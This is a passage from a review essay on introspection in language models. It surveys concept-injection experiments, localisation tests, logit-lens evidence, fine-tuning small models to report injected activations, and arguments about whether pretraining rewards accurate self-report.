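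Peak scores don't distinguish the 3B and 8B models in the ten-sentence evaluation, because both reached 100% on both tasks at their best setting. Gemma-4 26B, the top of the Gemma series, is also a smaller step up than its name implies. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which stores many blocks of parameters and uses only some of them for each token. About four billion parameters are active at a time, roughly as many as in the four-billion model below it.

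Godet came up with the idea of testing localisation. In his version, which used five sentences, accuracy rose above chance at around one billion parameters and improved steadily with size among open models of up to 32 billion. Godet had been sceptical, but wrote that the result changed his mind. He suspects that small models can tell where an injection happened but mostly fail, or decline, to say so when asked directly.

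Readers then tried other questions on the same task. Qwen2.5-14B picked the injected sentence 89.2% of the time when asked the standard question, 90.0% when asked "which is most abstract?", and 80.4% when asked which sentence stands out. The vectors in this test ran from specific words to general ones, such as from dog to animal, so the injection may have just made a sentence seem more abstract. Godet took the result as support, reasoning that the model perceives the injected thought and perceives it as abstract. He also asked the model which sentence it preferred, and its accuracy was at chance, so at least the injection does not make the model choose a sentence regardless of the question.

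In a harder test for his reading, another reader put typing errors into one sentence, left the activations unchanged, and asked Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B which sentence had the injected thought. Both chose the misspelled sentence every time. A sentence in French received 87% of the answers. When one sentence had typing errors and a different one had the injection, Qwen chose the misspelled one 94% of the time and the injected one 6%. Singh and colleagues found the same confusion between odd input and altered activations in a yes-or-no task.

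Localisation removes the bias towards answering yes, but it doesn't show what the model is sensitive to. Performance does improve with model size, but this may reflect a better ability to spot whichever sentence is odd and to connect oddness with the words "injected thought". Larger models ought to be better at that even if none of them monitors its own states.

### When the larger model does worse

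Researchers often measure a model's scale by its parameter count, which is easy to find for open models because developers publish it. Lederman and Mahowald compared two of the largest open models, using Lindsey's question and 821 concepts. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection on up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did so on up to 31.7%. Neither made a false claim on control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Llama did worse even though it has 405 billion parameters and Qwen has 235 billion. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, with only about 22 billion parameters active for each token.

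Capability depends on training data and on the amount and quality of training as well as on size, and Qwen3 is the newer of the two models. The comparison is evidence against the idea that bigger models introspect better. It is weak evidence about whether more capable models do, because two models from different companies differ in many other ways.

The gap also depends on the measure. Lederman and Mahowald exclude incoherent replies from their rates. Llama needed stronger injections than Qwen and tolerated them less well, so the two percentages are based on different selections of replies. If a reply must also name the right concept, the best rates are 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama, a difference too small to need explaining.

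These two models offer the best available evidence on whether the bias towards yes fades with scale. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of the bias on plain questions whose answer is no. Even on trials where the model answered no to the detection question, injection in the middle layers raised the odds of yes, often to between 10 and 1,000 times the level on control trials, but it lowered them on the plain questions. Godet's Mistral did not show this difference between the two kinds of question.

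A narrower bias remains. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at layer 30, with one of the injection strengths where Qwen said yes more often to the real question than to the others, it agreed on 29% of trials that it could feel itself having hands and on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates show how much a leading question can contribute to a headline figure like 53.9%.

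In *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* (2026), an independent researcher tested the same Llama model and found that it met Lindsey's full standard on none of 400 injected trials. That standard requires an immediate yes, the right concept and a coherent reply. Weak injections left the text coherent but didn't bring up the concept, and strong ones produced the concept in the middle of nonsense. The researcher tentatively concludes that introspective awareness in Lindsey's sense comes from Anthropic's particular post-training at the scale of its largest models and is not a general property of large post-trained models.

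The two Llama results conflict less than they seem to. The 31.7% counts every claim of detection, whether or not Llama named the right concept. It also comes from injection at layer 30, early in the network, whereas the replication injected at layers 70 to 100 because Opus 4.1 had done best about two thirds of the way through. When Lederman and Mahowald injected at layer 80, Llama named the right concept on only 0.7% of coherent trials, which would give at most about three successes in 400. The replication also used only two concepts and a compressed copy of the model. It shows that Llama does not reproduce the Claude result at the depth where Claude did best, but it falls well short of showing that Anthropic's post-training explains the difference.

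### Newer models, and the shape of the curve

Results from models stronger than Opus 4.1 would help most in testing whether stronger models introspect better. Lindsey ran his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and there is no known published concept-injection result for a later Claude model or for another company's 2026 flagship. A developer may have run the test without publishing it, but outsiders can't run it on closed models because injection requires access to the activations. Introspect-Bench, the set of tests that comes with *Me, Myself, and π*, does not fill the gap because it tests dispositions rather than temporary states.

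Self-report improves with capability to some extent. Opus 4 and 4.1 lead on three of Lindsey's four tasks, and localisation improves with size in two families of small models. But scores do not jump at any one level of capability, and the level at which models first beat chance depends on the task. For localisation it is one to three billion parameters, while for naming the concept unprompted after answering yes it is the largest Claude models.

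Some of the apparent threshold probably comes from the scoring, because Lindsey's standard requires a model to meet several criteria at once. As a simplified example, if there were three independent criteria, a model that met each one 30% of the time would succeed on 2.7% of trials, or about one in a sample of 50. A model that met each one 60% of the time would succeed on 21.6%. Doubling the underlying abilities would therefore raise the score from a rate easily mistaken for zero to roughly that of Opus 4.1.

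## Whether smaller models lack the ability or do not show it

A model may score near zero on the injected-thoughts task for any of three reasons. The ability may be absent, so that nothing the network computes could lead to a correct report. It may be present but unreported, with the injection registering inside the network while the model still answers no. Or it may be absent but quickly trainable, because the model lacks only some practice at the task. High capability would be a requirement for self-report only if small models lacked the ability and modest training could not supply it. Otherwise, self-report more plausibly appears late because training suppresses it or rarely rewards it.

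### A signal that the answer leaves out

In the blog post *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (2025), Theia Vogel tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that Alibaba built for programming. Vogel injected a concept while the model processed the first message and a fixed placeholder reply, then removed the injection before asking whether the model had detected one, so a correct answer had to come from what the model had stored about those earlier tokens. When Vogel injected "cat", the model replied that there had been no injected thought.

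Vogel then looked at the probabilities behind that reply. Without an injection, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.150%. With "cat" injected it gave 0.522%, and with "bread" 0.193%. An experimenter who only collected replies would need a few hundred with "cat" injected to expect one extra yes.

Next, Vogel added a passage to the prompt that explained how a transformer can draw on its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this passage, injecting "cat" raised the probability of yes from 0.757% to 53.1%, and injecting "bread" raised it to 20.2%. For questions whose answer is obviously no, injecting "cat" raised the average probability of yes only from 0.001% to 0.005%.

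*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the blog post, extended the test to nine concepts. On average, the plain question gave a yes probability of 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. With the passage in the prompt, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection, while false positives rose only to 0.8%. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors had almost no effect.

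They also used the logit lens to trace where in the network the yes arose. This method applies the model's final step, which turns activations into token probabilities, to the activations of an intermediate layer. That gives a rough picture of what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. The injection covered layers 21 to 42 of 64. A difference between injected and control runs emerged only around layer 48, peaked between layers 58 and 62, and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Near the peak, the probability of yes approached 100% in the best conditions. Vogel warns that the logit lens can mislead, but the same rise and fall appeared across prompts and in two larger models.

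The layers also held information about which concept it was. The model could not name the concept unaided, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts and read its choice at layer 62. With the most favourable prompt, it picked "programming" on 99.9% of trials and "death" on 89%, but it never picked "cats" or "bread".

It is unclear why the last layers weaken the signal. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations but test none of them. Training on human feedback may have discouraged models from claiming unusual abilities. Pretraining text may contain few such claims by AI systems, making "no" the more likely continuation. Or the question may be so unlike anything in training that the model defaults to a cautious "no".

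It is also unclear what the passage contributes. The conference abstract of *Latent Introspection* credits "accurate information about AI introspection mechanisms", while the current version of the paper describes a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The later wording fits the results better, because the accuracy of the information seems to matter little. The passage also helped when the rest of the prompt included the false claim that the researchers had retrained the model's weights. The model was then right on 84% of trials, averaged over injected and control trials, compared with 70% when the prompt described the experiment correctly. Without the passage, the model was right on 68% of trials when asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". That question is easier, though, because an injected concept may well be salient to a model that has not detected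 any alteration.

A control result also limits the claim. Some factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, confuse the model even without an injection. Injection shifted its answers to these questions by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions by more than it shifted the answer about injected thoughts. Part of the effect may therefore be that injection shifts any answer the model is unsure of.

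### Information in the network and ability in the model

Finding information inside a network does not show that the model can use it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The study used a localisation task with nine sentences and a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations just before it answers.

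After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a small fraction of 1% of the total, the probe found the right sentence on 98.3% of trials, while the model scored 11.1%, which is chance. In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe also beat chance on a network with random, untrained parameters, scoring 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when Rubin and colleagues shuffled the labels. Injected activations leave a trace in later tokens even in an untrained network, so the trace alone is not evidence of an ability.

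The signal in the Qwen model is better evidence than a separately trained classifier would give, because the logit lens uses the model's own output step. By layer 60, the network had already turned the trace into the word "yes". The early Olmo model seems more likely to have lacked the ability, because the information was there but nothing connected it to the answer. But that model already had all of its 32 billion parameters and lacked only training. The measured accuracy depends on the set-up, which Rubin and colleagues chose after trying many. When they injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished base model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

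*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* shows more directly how a model can have the right information and not report it. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Without training for the task, models with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters named the right position on 54%, 44% and 66% of trials with an injection, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These rates are inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in a preliminary test.

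The researchers then looked for the responsible attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. One or two heads in a later layer help determine which position the model names. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influences whether it names a position at all. When the researchers replaced this middle group's outputs with what they would have been without an injection, the models answered "none" more often, even if the later heads still supplied the position.

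Post-training may also keep models from showing an ability they have. It teaches them to refuse certain requests, and may teach them to deny having thoughts or internal states. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the refusal behaviour of Gemma3-27B raised its detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The rate at which it both detected an injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Four other models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, gave similar results.

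The 24.1% is close to the 20% that Lindsey found for Opus 4.1, although the Claude models made no false claims and the two tests used different concepts. If a 27-billion-parameter model can come that close once a learned habit is removed, raw rates across a series of models partly reflect how strongly each developer trained that habit.

### Steady growth that looks like a jump

Small probabilities hide large differences, and a change of scale makes them visible. If p is the probability of yes, then

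log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a choice between yes and no, the log-odds are the difference between the two answers' scores, the quantity Godet tracked. Influences inside the network add together on this scale but not on the percentage scale.

The Qwen model's detection rates of 0.3% and 39.9% correspond to log-odds of −5.81 and −0.41. Suppose a developer releases five models, each slightly more capable than the last, and the log-odds of a correct yes rise by 1.35 from each model to the next.

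| Model | Log-odds of yes | Probability of yes | Expected yes answers in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5.81 | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| B | −4.46 | 1.1% | 0.6 |
| C | −3.11 | 4.3% | 2 |
| D | −1.76 | 14.7% | 7 |
| E | −0.41 | 39.9% | 20 |

An experimenter who ran 50 trials per model would probably report that A and B lack the ability, that C is doubtful, and that D and E have it, even though each step from one model to the next was the same size. If the experimenter always took the model's most probable word instead of sampling, all five models would answer no every time, and a model one step beyond E would always answer yes.

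The steps in this example are invented, and the two endpoints come from one model with two different prompts. No published study reports the log-odds for a series of increasingly capable models under the same conditions. The example shows only that a sudden rise in percentages is compatible with steady growth inside the network.

Log-odds also help to separate a stronger signal from a greater readiness to say yes. In the Qwen averages, the injection raised the log-odds by roughly 0.4 with the plain question, a figure that rounding makes uncertain, and by 4.4 with the passage. The passage alone, with no injection, raised them by 1.4. It therefore did more than make the model readier to say yes. Vogel's figures for "cat" suggest where some of the rest came from:

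| Text added to the prompt | Yes without injection | Yes with injection | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.3 |
| Passage on introspection | 0.757% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| Same passage, wrong location of the injection | 3.296% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 0.020% | 4.2% | 5.4 |

In log-odds, the injection had about the same effect with the passage as with the filler, although the passage looks far better in percentages. Length probably explains this, since Vogel injected the concept throughout the first message and a longer message gives the injection more tokens to affect. The passage's content mostly raised the starting probability, from 0.020% to 0.757%. These results cover only one concept, however. In a forum post about the paper, the same team (vgel, Vaněk and colleagues) describes the average shift from filler as much smaller than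 the shift from the passage.

The same calculation applies to the refusal result. The rise in detection from 10.8% to 63.8% is an increase of 2.7 in log-odds. If removing the refusal behaviour also raised the log-odds on control trials by 2.7, the false-positive rate of 7.3% would have been about 0.5% before the removal, and a test with 100 control trials would more often than not record no false positives. The figures are therefore what we would expect if Gemma had been equally sensitive to injections all along and had only become more likely to report them.

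Researchers have had a similar dispute about other abilities. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which are missing in smaller models and appear suddenly once size or computation passes a threshold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness may result from the choice of measure. All-or-nothing measures, such as whether an answer matches exactly, show sharp jumps, while the probability of the correct token rises smoothly in the same models.

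*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes two later replies. Du and colleagues found that a tipping point remains under continuous measures when the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, falls to a certain level. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a lower loss have it and models with a higher loss lack it. Lu and colleagues concluded that supposedly emergent abilities combine memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

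Lindsey's success rate is an all-or-nothing measure. The Qwen results fit Schaeffer's argument, since a continuous measure revealed an effect of injection that did not appear in the replies. Du's reply is a reason not to assume that the log-odds would rise smoothly if someone measured them across models. But Du's definition fits self-report poorly, because the production and helpful-only versions of a Claude model can differ on the task despite their shared pretraining. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that two models can predict text equally well and still differ greatly in which abilities they show.

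The survey also discusses whether an ability that looks sudden only under a yes-or-no measure should count as emergent. The answer depends on the purpose. A detection rate of 0.3% is as useless as zero to someone who wants a model to report tampering, so the threshold in percentages is real. The log-odds are more informative for finding out whether small models lack something that large ones have.

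### Training small models to report injections

Light training can produce high detection rates in models that start near zero. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven post-trained open models on injections of 500 concepts, making four passes over the data and adjusting only small add-on modules. In half of the detection examples, the model had to report the injected concept. In the other half, it had to give a negative answer because the suggested concept was wrong, the injection was random noise, or there was no injection. Rivera and Africa then tested the models on 121 concepts not used in training.

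| Model | Detection before | Detection after | Correct concept named after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models claimed a detection on control trials. Size explains little of the variation in detection. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model detected more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model detected about twice as much as a Llama model of almost the same size. Rivera and Africa do not know what makes some families easier to train.

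In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami and colleagues trained Llama models as small as one billion parameters on localisation with ten sentences. Averaged over all layers and strengths, the smallest model's accuracy rose from chance level to 60.6%. The three-billion and eight-billion models, which had started slightly above chance, reached 34.7% and 28.3%. The smallest model may have done best partly because the training injected only at layers 0 to 15, while the test also covered deeper layers, of which the larger models have many more.

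*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses the lightest training. It leaves every parameter of Gemma3-27B unchanged and trains one vector, which is added to the activations at a fixed layer for every input. On 100 concepts outside the training set, this vector raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept by about 55 points, with no false positives.

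The added bias vector is the same on injected and control trials, so it cannot indicate whether an injection took place. The rest of the network, which the training did not change, must distinguish the two kinds of trial. The vector is therefore better evidence of an unreported ability than ordinary fine-tuning, which could build a new detector. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also concludes that the vector lowers the threshold for an accurate report and mainly makes the style of reporting more assertive.

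Rivera and Africa's results fall between these two explanations. In their trained Gemma model, the disturbance from an injection gradually changes direction as it passes through the layers, until the disturbances from very different concepts point in nearly the same direction. A single linear formula predicts most of this change. A similar formula works almost as well for the untrained model, but the disturbance ends up pointing in a direction that the trained model would not detect as an injection. They conclude that the training redirected an existing computation rather than building a new one.

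### Detecting steering or introspecting?

Singh and colleagues object that fine-tuning may install a mechanism that works only for the trained task. Even very reliable performance on that task would then not show that the model has a general capacity. Researchers can test this objection by measuring how far a trained skill extends beyond its training.

Rivera and Africa tried ten other ways of deriving a vector for a concept, and adjusted all the vectors to the same length. Detection depended on the angle between the new vector and the one the original method would have produced, so the model had learned to recognise one family of directions. Methods whose vectors pointed in a similar direction to the original gave detection rates of 64% to 96%. The other methods gave 1% to 9%, and random directions gave 0%.

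The researchers see it as an advantage that the model answered no on 94% of trials in which the injected vector was random noise. But noise alters the activations as much as a concept does, and the model had been trained to answer no to it. A model that reports concept vectors but answers no to noise of the same size is classifying injections, so its answers don't show whether someone changed its activations.

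The trained models also did not use their detections. Rivera and Africa injected vectors that push a model towards a particular wrong answer to a factual question. After the detection training, all five models tested gave that wrong answer more often, by 4 to 25 points. The training also damaged some models' general abilities. Gemma's score on a school mathematics test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although slightly weakening the add-on modules recovered some of the loss and kept detection at 100%.

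Hahami and colleagues report an apparently more general transfer. They trained models on localisation, then tested them on strength comparison, which the training had not covered. In the smallest model, average accuracy on the new task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing gives 50%, so the training raised a systematically wrong model to about chance. The 52.2% also comes from a version of the training that taught the model to name the concept as well, not from the version that reached 60.6% on finding the sentence. In the larger models, average gains were between zero and about four points.

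Results were better at the best single combination of layer and strength, where the smallest model's accuracy on the new task rose from 49.9% to 100%. The skill therefore does carry over at some settings. The training also did little harm to general ability. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the skill extends to natural situations, such as conflicts in a model's own reasoning. The reporting skill that Tang and colleagues trained was similarly narrow.

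The transfer results therefore largely support the objection. Training teaches small models to report particular kinds of injection, but there is no evidence yet that it teaches them to report their internal states in general. The objection is weaker against the narrower conclusion that models need not be large to detect injections. The main result for Opus 4 and 4.1 was also about detecting injections, so if that skill is too narrow to count as introspection in a trained small model, researchers need to test how broad it is in the large models too.

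### From small models to large ones

A model with 32 billion parameters shows a signal of injection without any training for the task, and a model with one billion can locate injections after a little training. Detecting or locating an injection therefore does not require a model as capable as Opus 4. Large models may still be better at this, and these results do not show that Claude detects injections by the same mechanism.

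Findings about what brings out the ability transfer poorly, even between open models. The passage that helped the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model also helped Qwen2.5-72B, which reached 88.6% accuracy, but it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. In the smaller Qwen model, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve how well the model picked the concept from a list, which suggests a common underlying ability. Neither larger model showed a significant link between the two.

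Comparing a small model after elicitation with a large one before it would also be a mistake. Vogel and the researchers who followed tried many prompts on small models, while Lindsey's ranking of the nine Claude models rests on one main prompt. Better prompts might reveal unreported ability in the weaker Claude models and so shrink the gap. They might equally raise the Opus models' scores, and vgel and colleagues suggest that the 20% rate may be a lower bound on the signal inside Claude. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested the two Qwen models with the same passage, the larger one still did better, though the smaller one is a specialised programming model.

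Training experiments show what small models can learn when they are rewarded for it. The results weaken one explanation for the failures of small models, namely that these models have too few parameters for the task. They do not explain how Claude came to detect injections without such training.

Evidence for a real capability requirement would be a small model that still fails after good prompts and light training, while larger models of the same family succeed with the same prompts and training. The Llama 3 models come closest to this pattern. After identical training, the detection rate was 43% for the model with eight billion parameters and 87% for the one with 70 billion. But the smaller model still learned a good deal, and Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of about its size learned twice as much.

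## Why pretraining gives almost no reason to report internal states

Small models can learn to report injections when training rewards such reports. Ordinary training never rewards them directly, so if a model can make them anyway, the ability must come from something else that training rewards. Models see most of their training text in pretraining, and there is a simple argument that pretraining gives them almost no reason to report their own states.

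### The argument in steps

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an online essay about Lindsey's study and earlier experiments, makes the case in most detail. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretraining rewards a model only for giving a high probability to the next token of a text that somebody else wrote.
2. When such a text contains a first-person report, such as "I feel tired", the report describes its author's state.
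3. The correct next token therefore doesn't depend on the activations of the model that is predicting it.
4. So the model learns to imitate the way people talk about their inner lives, and gains nothing by consulting its own activations to do it.

The essay illustrates this with an invented Reddit thread about mental imagery. One user asks what others see when they look inward, and another begins a reply with "When I try to examine my visual perception, I". A person guessing the next words would think about what Reddit users tend to write. Their own imagery would help only to the extent that they and the Reddit user are both human. Introspection would help a language model even less, because its internal workings probably differ a good deal from the Reddit user's. To predict the reply, the model needs to understand people far more than it needs to understand itself.

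A commenter on the essay objected that the internet is full of people introspecting, so pretraining does teach models what a person would say after doing so. But the commenter called this "training in acting". If a model's processes differ from human ones, we should expect its imitation of human answers to hide the difference.

An accurate self-report can even lower the model's training score. Suppose a diary contains the words "All morning I kept thinking about", the next word is "Anna", and the concept of bread is strongly active in the model. If the model ignores that concept and gives "Anna" a probability of 0.2, its score on that token, the log-probability, is −1.61. If it instead reports its own state and moves half its probability to "bread", "Anna" gets 0.1 and the score drops to −2.30. Training then shifts the parameters away from whatever caused the report. The forum post *Ways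 training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* concludes that training rewards answering questions about introspection as the training text does, whatever the model could observe in itself, so even a model that could introspect might learn never to do so when asked.

People learn to describe themselves among others who can check what they say. If a child insists that she isn't tired and then falls asleep at the table, her parents can tell her that she was. Another commenter on the essay suggested that humans evolved to introspect because they teach one another. An experienced toolmaker who can explain why he struck the flint higher up this time passes on the skill faster than one who can't, and even a vague explanation helps a little. The learner's next flint shows whether the explanation was any good. The essayist agreed that introspection has a social use but still found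 its evolution puzzling, since poor introspection seems of little value, and suspected that it is partly a by-product of other traits. Pretraining provides no such check on self-descriptions, because it only corrects a model towards the words in the training text.

If the argument is right, models should be bad at reporting facts about their own processing that no author ever wrote about, such as the number of tokens in a phrase. The essay cites a 2024 benchmark by Laine and colleagues, who asked models to count the tokens in strings of three to 20 tokens. GPT-4 did best, with 12% correct, compared with about 6% for uniform guessing. This fits the argument, but the failure may have another cause. An attention layer receives a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, which makes counting awkward, and models often gather a word's meaning at its last token and make little use of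 the others.

### The formal version

Let x be the text so far, r the next token that the author wrote, and h the model's activations. With fixed parameters, the network always computes the same activations from the same text, so h is a function of x:

h = f(x)

Conditional mutual information measures how much knowing h reduces the uncertainty about r for somebody who already knows x. It equals

I(r; h | x) = H(h | x) − H(h | x, r)

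where H(h | x) is the uncertainty about h that remains once x is known. Since x settles h completely, nothing remains, and both terms are zero:

I(r; h | x) = 0

Given the preceding text x, the author's next word r doesn't depend on the model's activations h, so P(r | x, h) = P(r | x). If ten different models read the same page, they have ten different sets of activations, but the author's next word is the same for all of them.

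Random noise in the network doesn't change this result. Some developers train with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, so the activations depend on a random draw as well as on the text. But the draw had no effect on which word the author wrote next, so the activations still carry no information about that word beyond what the preceding text provides.

Concept injection adds information to a model's activations that the text doesn't contain. If an experimenter adds a vector for bread, a correct answer to "What is the injected thought about?" depends on that vector, and someone who had only the text would have to guess. The injection experiments therefore test models in the one kind of situation where reading their own activations gives them new information, and pretraining contains no such situations.

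The formula also implies that if nobody has tampered with the network, any true statement about its activations is a function of the text. An observer with a copy of the parameters and unlimited computing power could therefore work it out. The model's only possible advantage over an outside observer in reporting such activations is that it may need less computation, which is how Song and colleagues define privileged access.

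### What a limited predictor can gain

Mutual information doesn't account for the computation needed to use the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), by Xu and colleagues, illustrates this with an example from cryptography. An enemy's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but an eavesdropper who can't break the code learns nothing from them. The paper defines information relative to a set V of predictors, such as all those that can run within a given amount of computation. Let H_V(r | x) be the lowest average value of −log₂ P(r) that any predictor in V can achieve from x. The information about r that predictors in V can use in x is the lowest average they can achieve without x, minus H_V(r | x).

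A conditional version, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also uses, measures what one variable adds to another. For activations and text it is

I_V(h → r | x) = H_V(r | x) − H_V(r | x, h)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary conditional information, which is zero. If V is a limited set of predictors, it can be positive. Unlike ordinary information, usable information can also increase through processing. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting a text increases the information a limited reader can use from it.

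Consider a detective novel whose last page contains the words "The murderer was". The preceding text determines the name, but a predictor that can do only a little computation at that point may not be able to deduce it from 90,000 words. Suppose the best such predictor gives the right name a probability of 0.25 from the text alone and 0.5 if it also has notes made during the reading. The notes contain only information from the novel, but they reduce the predictor's loss on the name from two bits to one.

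A transformer's earlier activations serve as notes for its later layers. Each layer can do only a fixed amount of computation per token, so a layer that had to start again from the raw text would do much worse than one that uses earlier layers' results. Pretraining on almost any text therefore strongly rewards models for reading their own earlier activations, and in this sense even the smallest transformers have access to their own internal states.

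Models gain a great deal in pretraining by using their activations, but almost nothing by describing them. For example, pretraining rewards a model for predicting the murderer's name at the end of a detective novel. It doesn't reward the model for saying that it had already settled on the butler by chapter nine, because the novelist wrote no such sentence.

Rubin and colleagues' probe found a trace in untrained networks that reaches later text even when the prompt contains no question or instructions. After a strong injection of a random vector, the probe picked the right sentence on 21.5% of trials from the activations 256 tokens after the list, compared with 10.9% without an injection. A model only has to learn to connect such traces to words, but pretraining text seems to give it little reason to do so.

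### Does predicting text ever reward self-monitoring?

Lindsey points to one case where pretraining might give a model reason to consult its own internal states. Knowing whether the last few tokens were surprising helps predict what comes next. Unlikely words suggest that the text is of an unpredictable kind, and sometimes they lead to a particular continuation. The essayist's example is a forum comment that suddenly contains "2awsvb gi8k", after which the next sentence may well blame a cat on the keyboard. A network could judge from scratch how surprising a token is, but it has already computed its own expectation one token earlier, and looking that up takes less computation. Lindsey thinks Opus 4 and 4.1 do this when they judge whether they meant to write a word that he had put into their answer. The essayist accepts that models probably reuse their earlier predictions but prefers to call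 this efficient reuse, with no representation of the model's own state as such.

Checking tokens against past predictions seems the best candidate for a real incentive to report internal states, because the model's expectation is an internal state and comparing it with the text helps the model predict. But the comparison helps in nearly all text, and small models should benefit from it as much as large ones, so it gives no reason for the ability to appear late. The ability is also narrow. In the essay's analogy, animals that needed only to tell day from night would have evolved some sensitivity to light, but we shouldn't expect them to have colour vision. Likewise, a model that checks tokens against its past predictions need not be able to report anything else about itself.

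There is also evidence that surprise doesn't explain everything models can do. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed two sentences to eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, disturbed the activations of one sentence with dropout or random noise, and asked which had been perturbed. At suitable dropout or noise strengths, all the models chose correctly about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. The researchers checked whether the models were just choosing the sentence that had become less probable, and found that this didn't explain the results for most of them.

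Dropout might also give a network an incentive to monitor its own activations during pretraining, because the network could benefit from detecting which activations are damaged and relying on the others. According to the developers' documentation, however, none of the eight models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested had been trained with dropout or Gaussian noise. They leave open whether models trained with such noise would recognise it better.

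### Predicting the minds of characters

Lindsey's second conjecture concerns his experiment in which models had to name an injected thought while copying out an unrelated sentence. Pretraining text is full of characters with beliefs and intentions, and a model that tracks these can better predict what the characters will do and say. Suppose that in a story, Anna leaves a key in a drawer and Ben moves it to a shelf while she is out. When Anna comes back, she says "I think it's in the", and the right next word is "drawer". To predict it, the network has to represent Anna's belief separately from the key's actual location, retrieve that belief when she speaks, and put it into the first person. After post-training, the character speaking is usually the assistant. Lindsey suggests that the same machinery may then report whatever the network represents as the assistant's thoughts, including a concept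 injected by an experimenter.

If this is right, we can't infer from imitation that models lack access to their own states, because learning to imitate other people's self-reports would build most of what a model needs to report on itself. The incentive to learn this would also be much stronger than the argument allows, since it helps predict stories, interviews and forum posts. This would fit the finding that all nine Claude models did far better than chance on that task.

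The difficulty is the link between the character and the network. The network represents Anna's belief but doesn't hold it the way Anna does. The essay compares a conversation in which a reporter asks Spider-Man about his values with one in which a villain offers him a partnership. A base model can make his answers consistent by drawing on what it knows about Spider-Man, without examining itself. The assistant may be another such character. The essayist adds that pretraining never gives a model a reason to take "I" as referring to itself. For the conjecture to yield self-reports, the network has to treat some of its activations as the assistant's thoughts, and Lindsey leaves open how far models do this. Lederman and Mahowald found that, at many layers, their Qwen model was as likely to attribute an injection to a different model as to itself, which suggests that the link can be weak.

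Lindsey offers this as speculation and ran no experiment on it. Researchers could test it by comparing models whose training differed only in how much fiction and dialogue the pretraining text contained. If introspective reports come from machinery for modeling characters' minds, the models trained on more fiction and dialogue should report injected concepts better.

### Text written by models

The essay notes that some pretraining text already comes from language models. The model being trained still didn't write that text, but we can't assume that the first-person reports in it describe a human. A model predicting the output of an earlier version of itself has more reason to examine its own internal states than one predicting a Reddit user, because the earlier version may work in a similar way.

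Training still rewards matching the words, though. If the earlier model claimed to have read its poem aloud several times, as Gemini did, the new one learns to make the same claim. The formal result also still holds. Even if the text came from an exact copy of the model, the activations would add no information beyond the context, unless something besides the visible text had influenced the copy.

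Accurate reports in transcripts of injection experiments could train later models to make false ones. In the original experiment, the model said that it noticed a thought about bread because an experimenter had injected one. A later model that reads the transcript in pretraining gets the same words without the injection, so it learns to say that it notices a thought about bread when there is none. Papers about introspection may have a milder effect. Models learn from them what such experiments are, and when Vogel put the abstract of Lindsey's paper in a prompt, a small Qwen model became much more likely to report injections. Control trials, in which nothing is injected, give some protection, since a model that had only learned to say yes would say yes there too. Lindsey's study also can't have been in the training data of the models he tested.

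### From a weak incentive to a late ability

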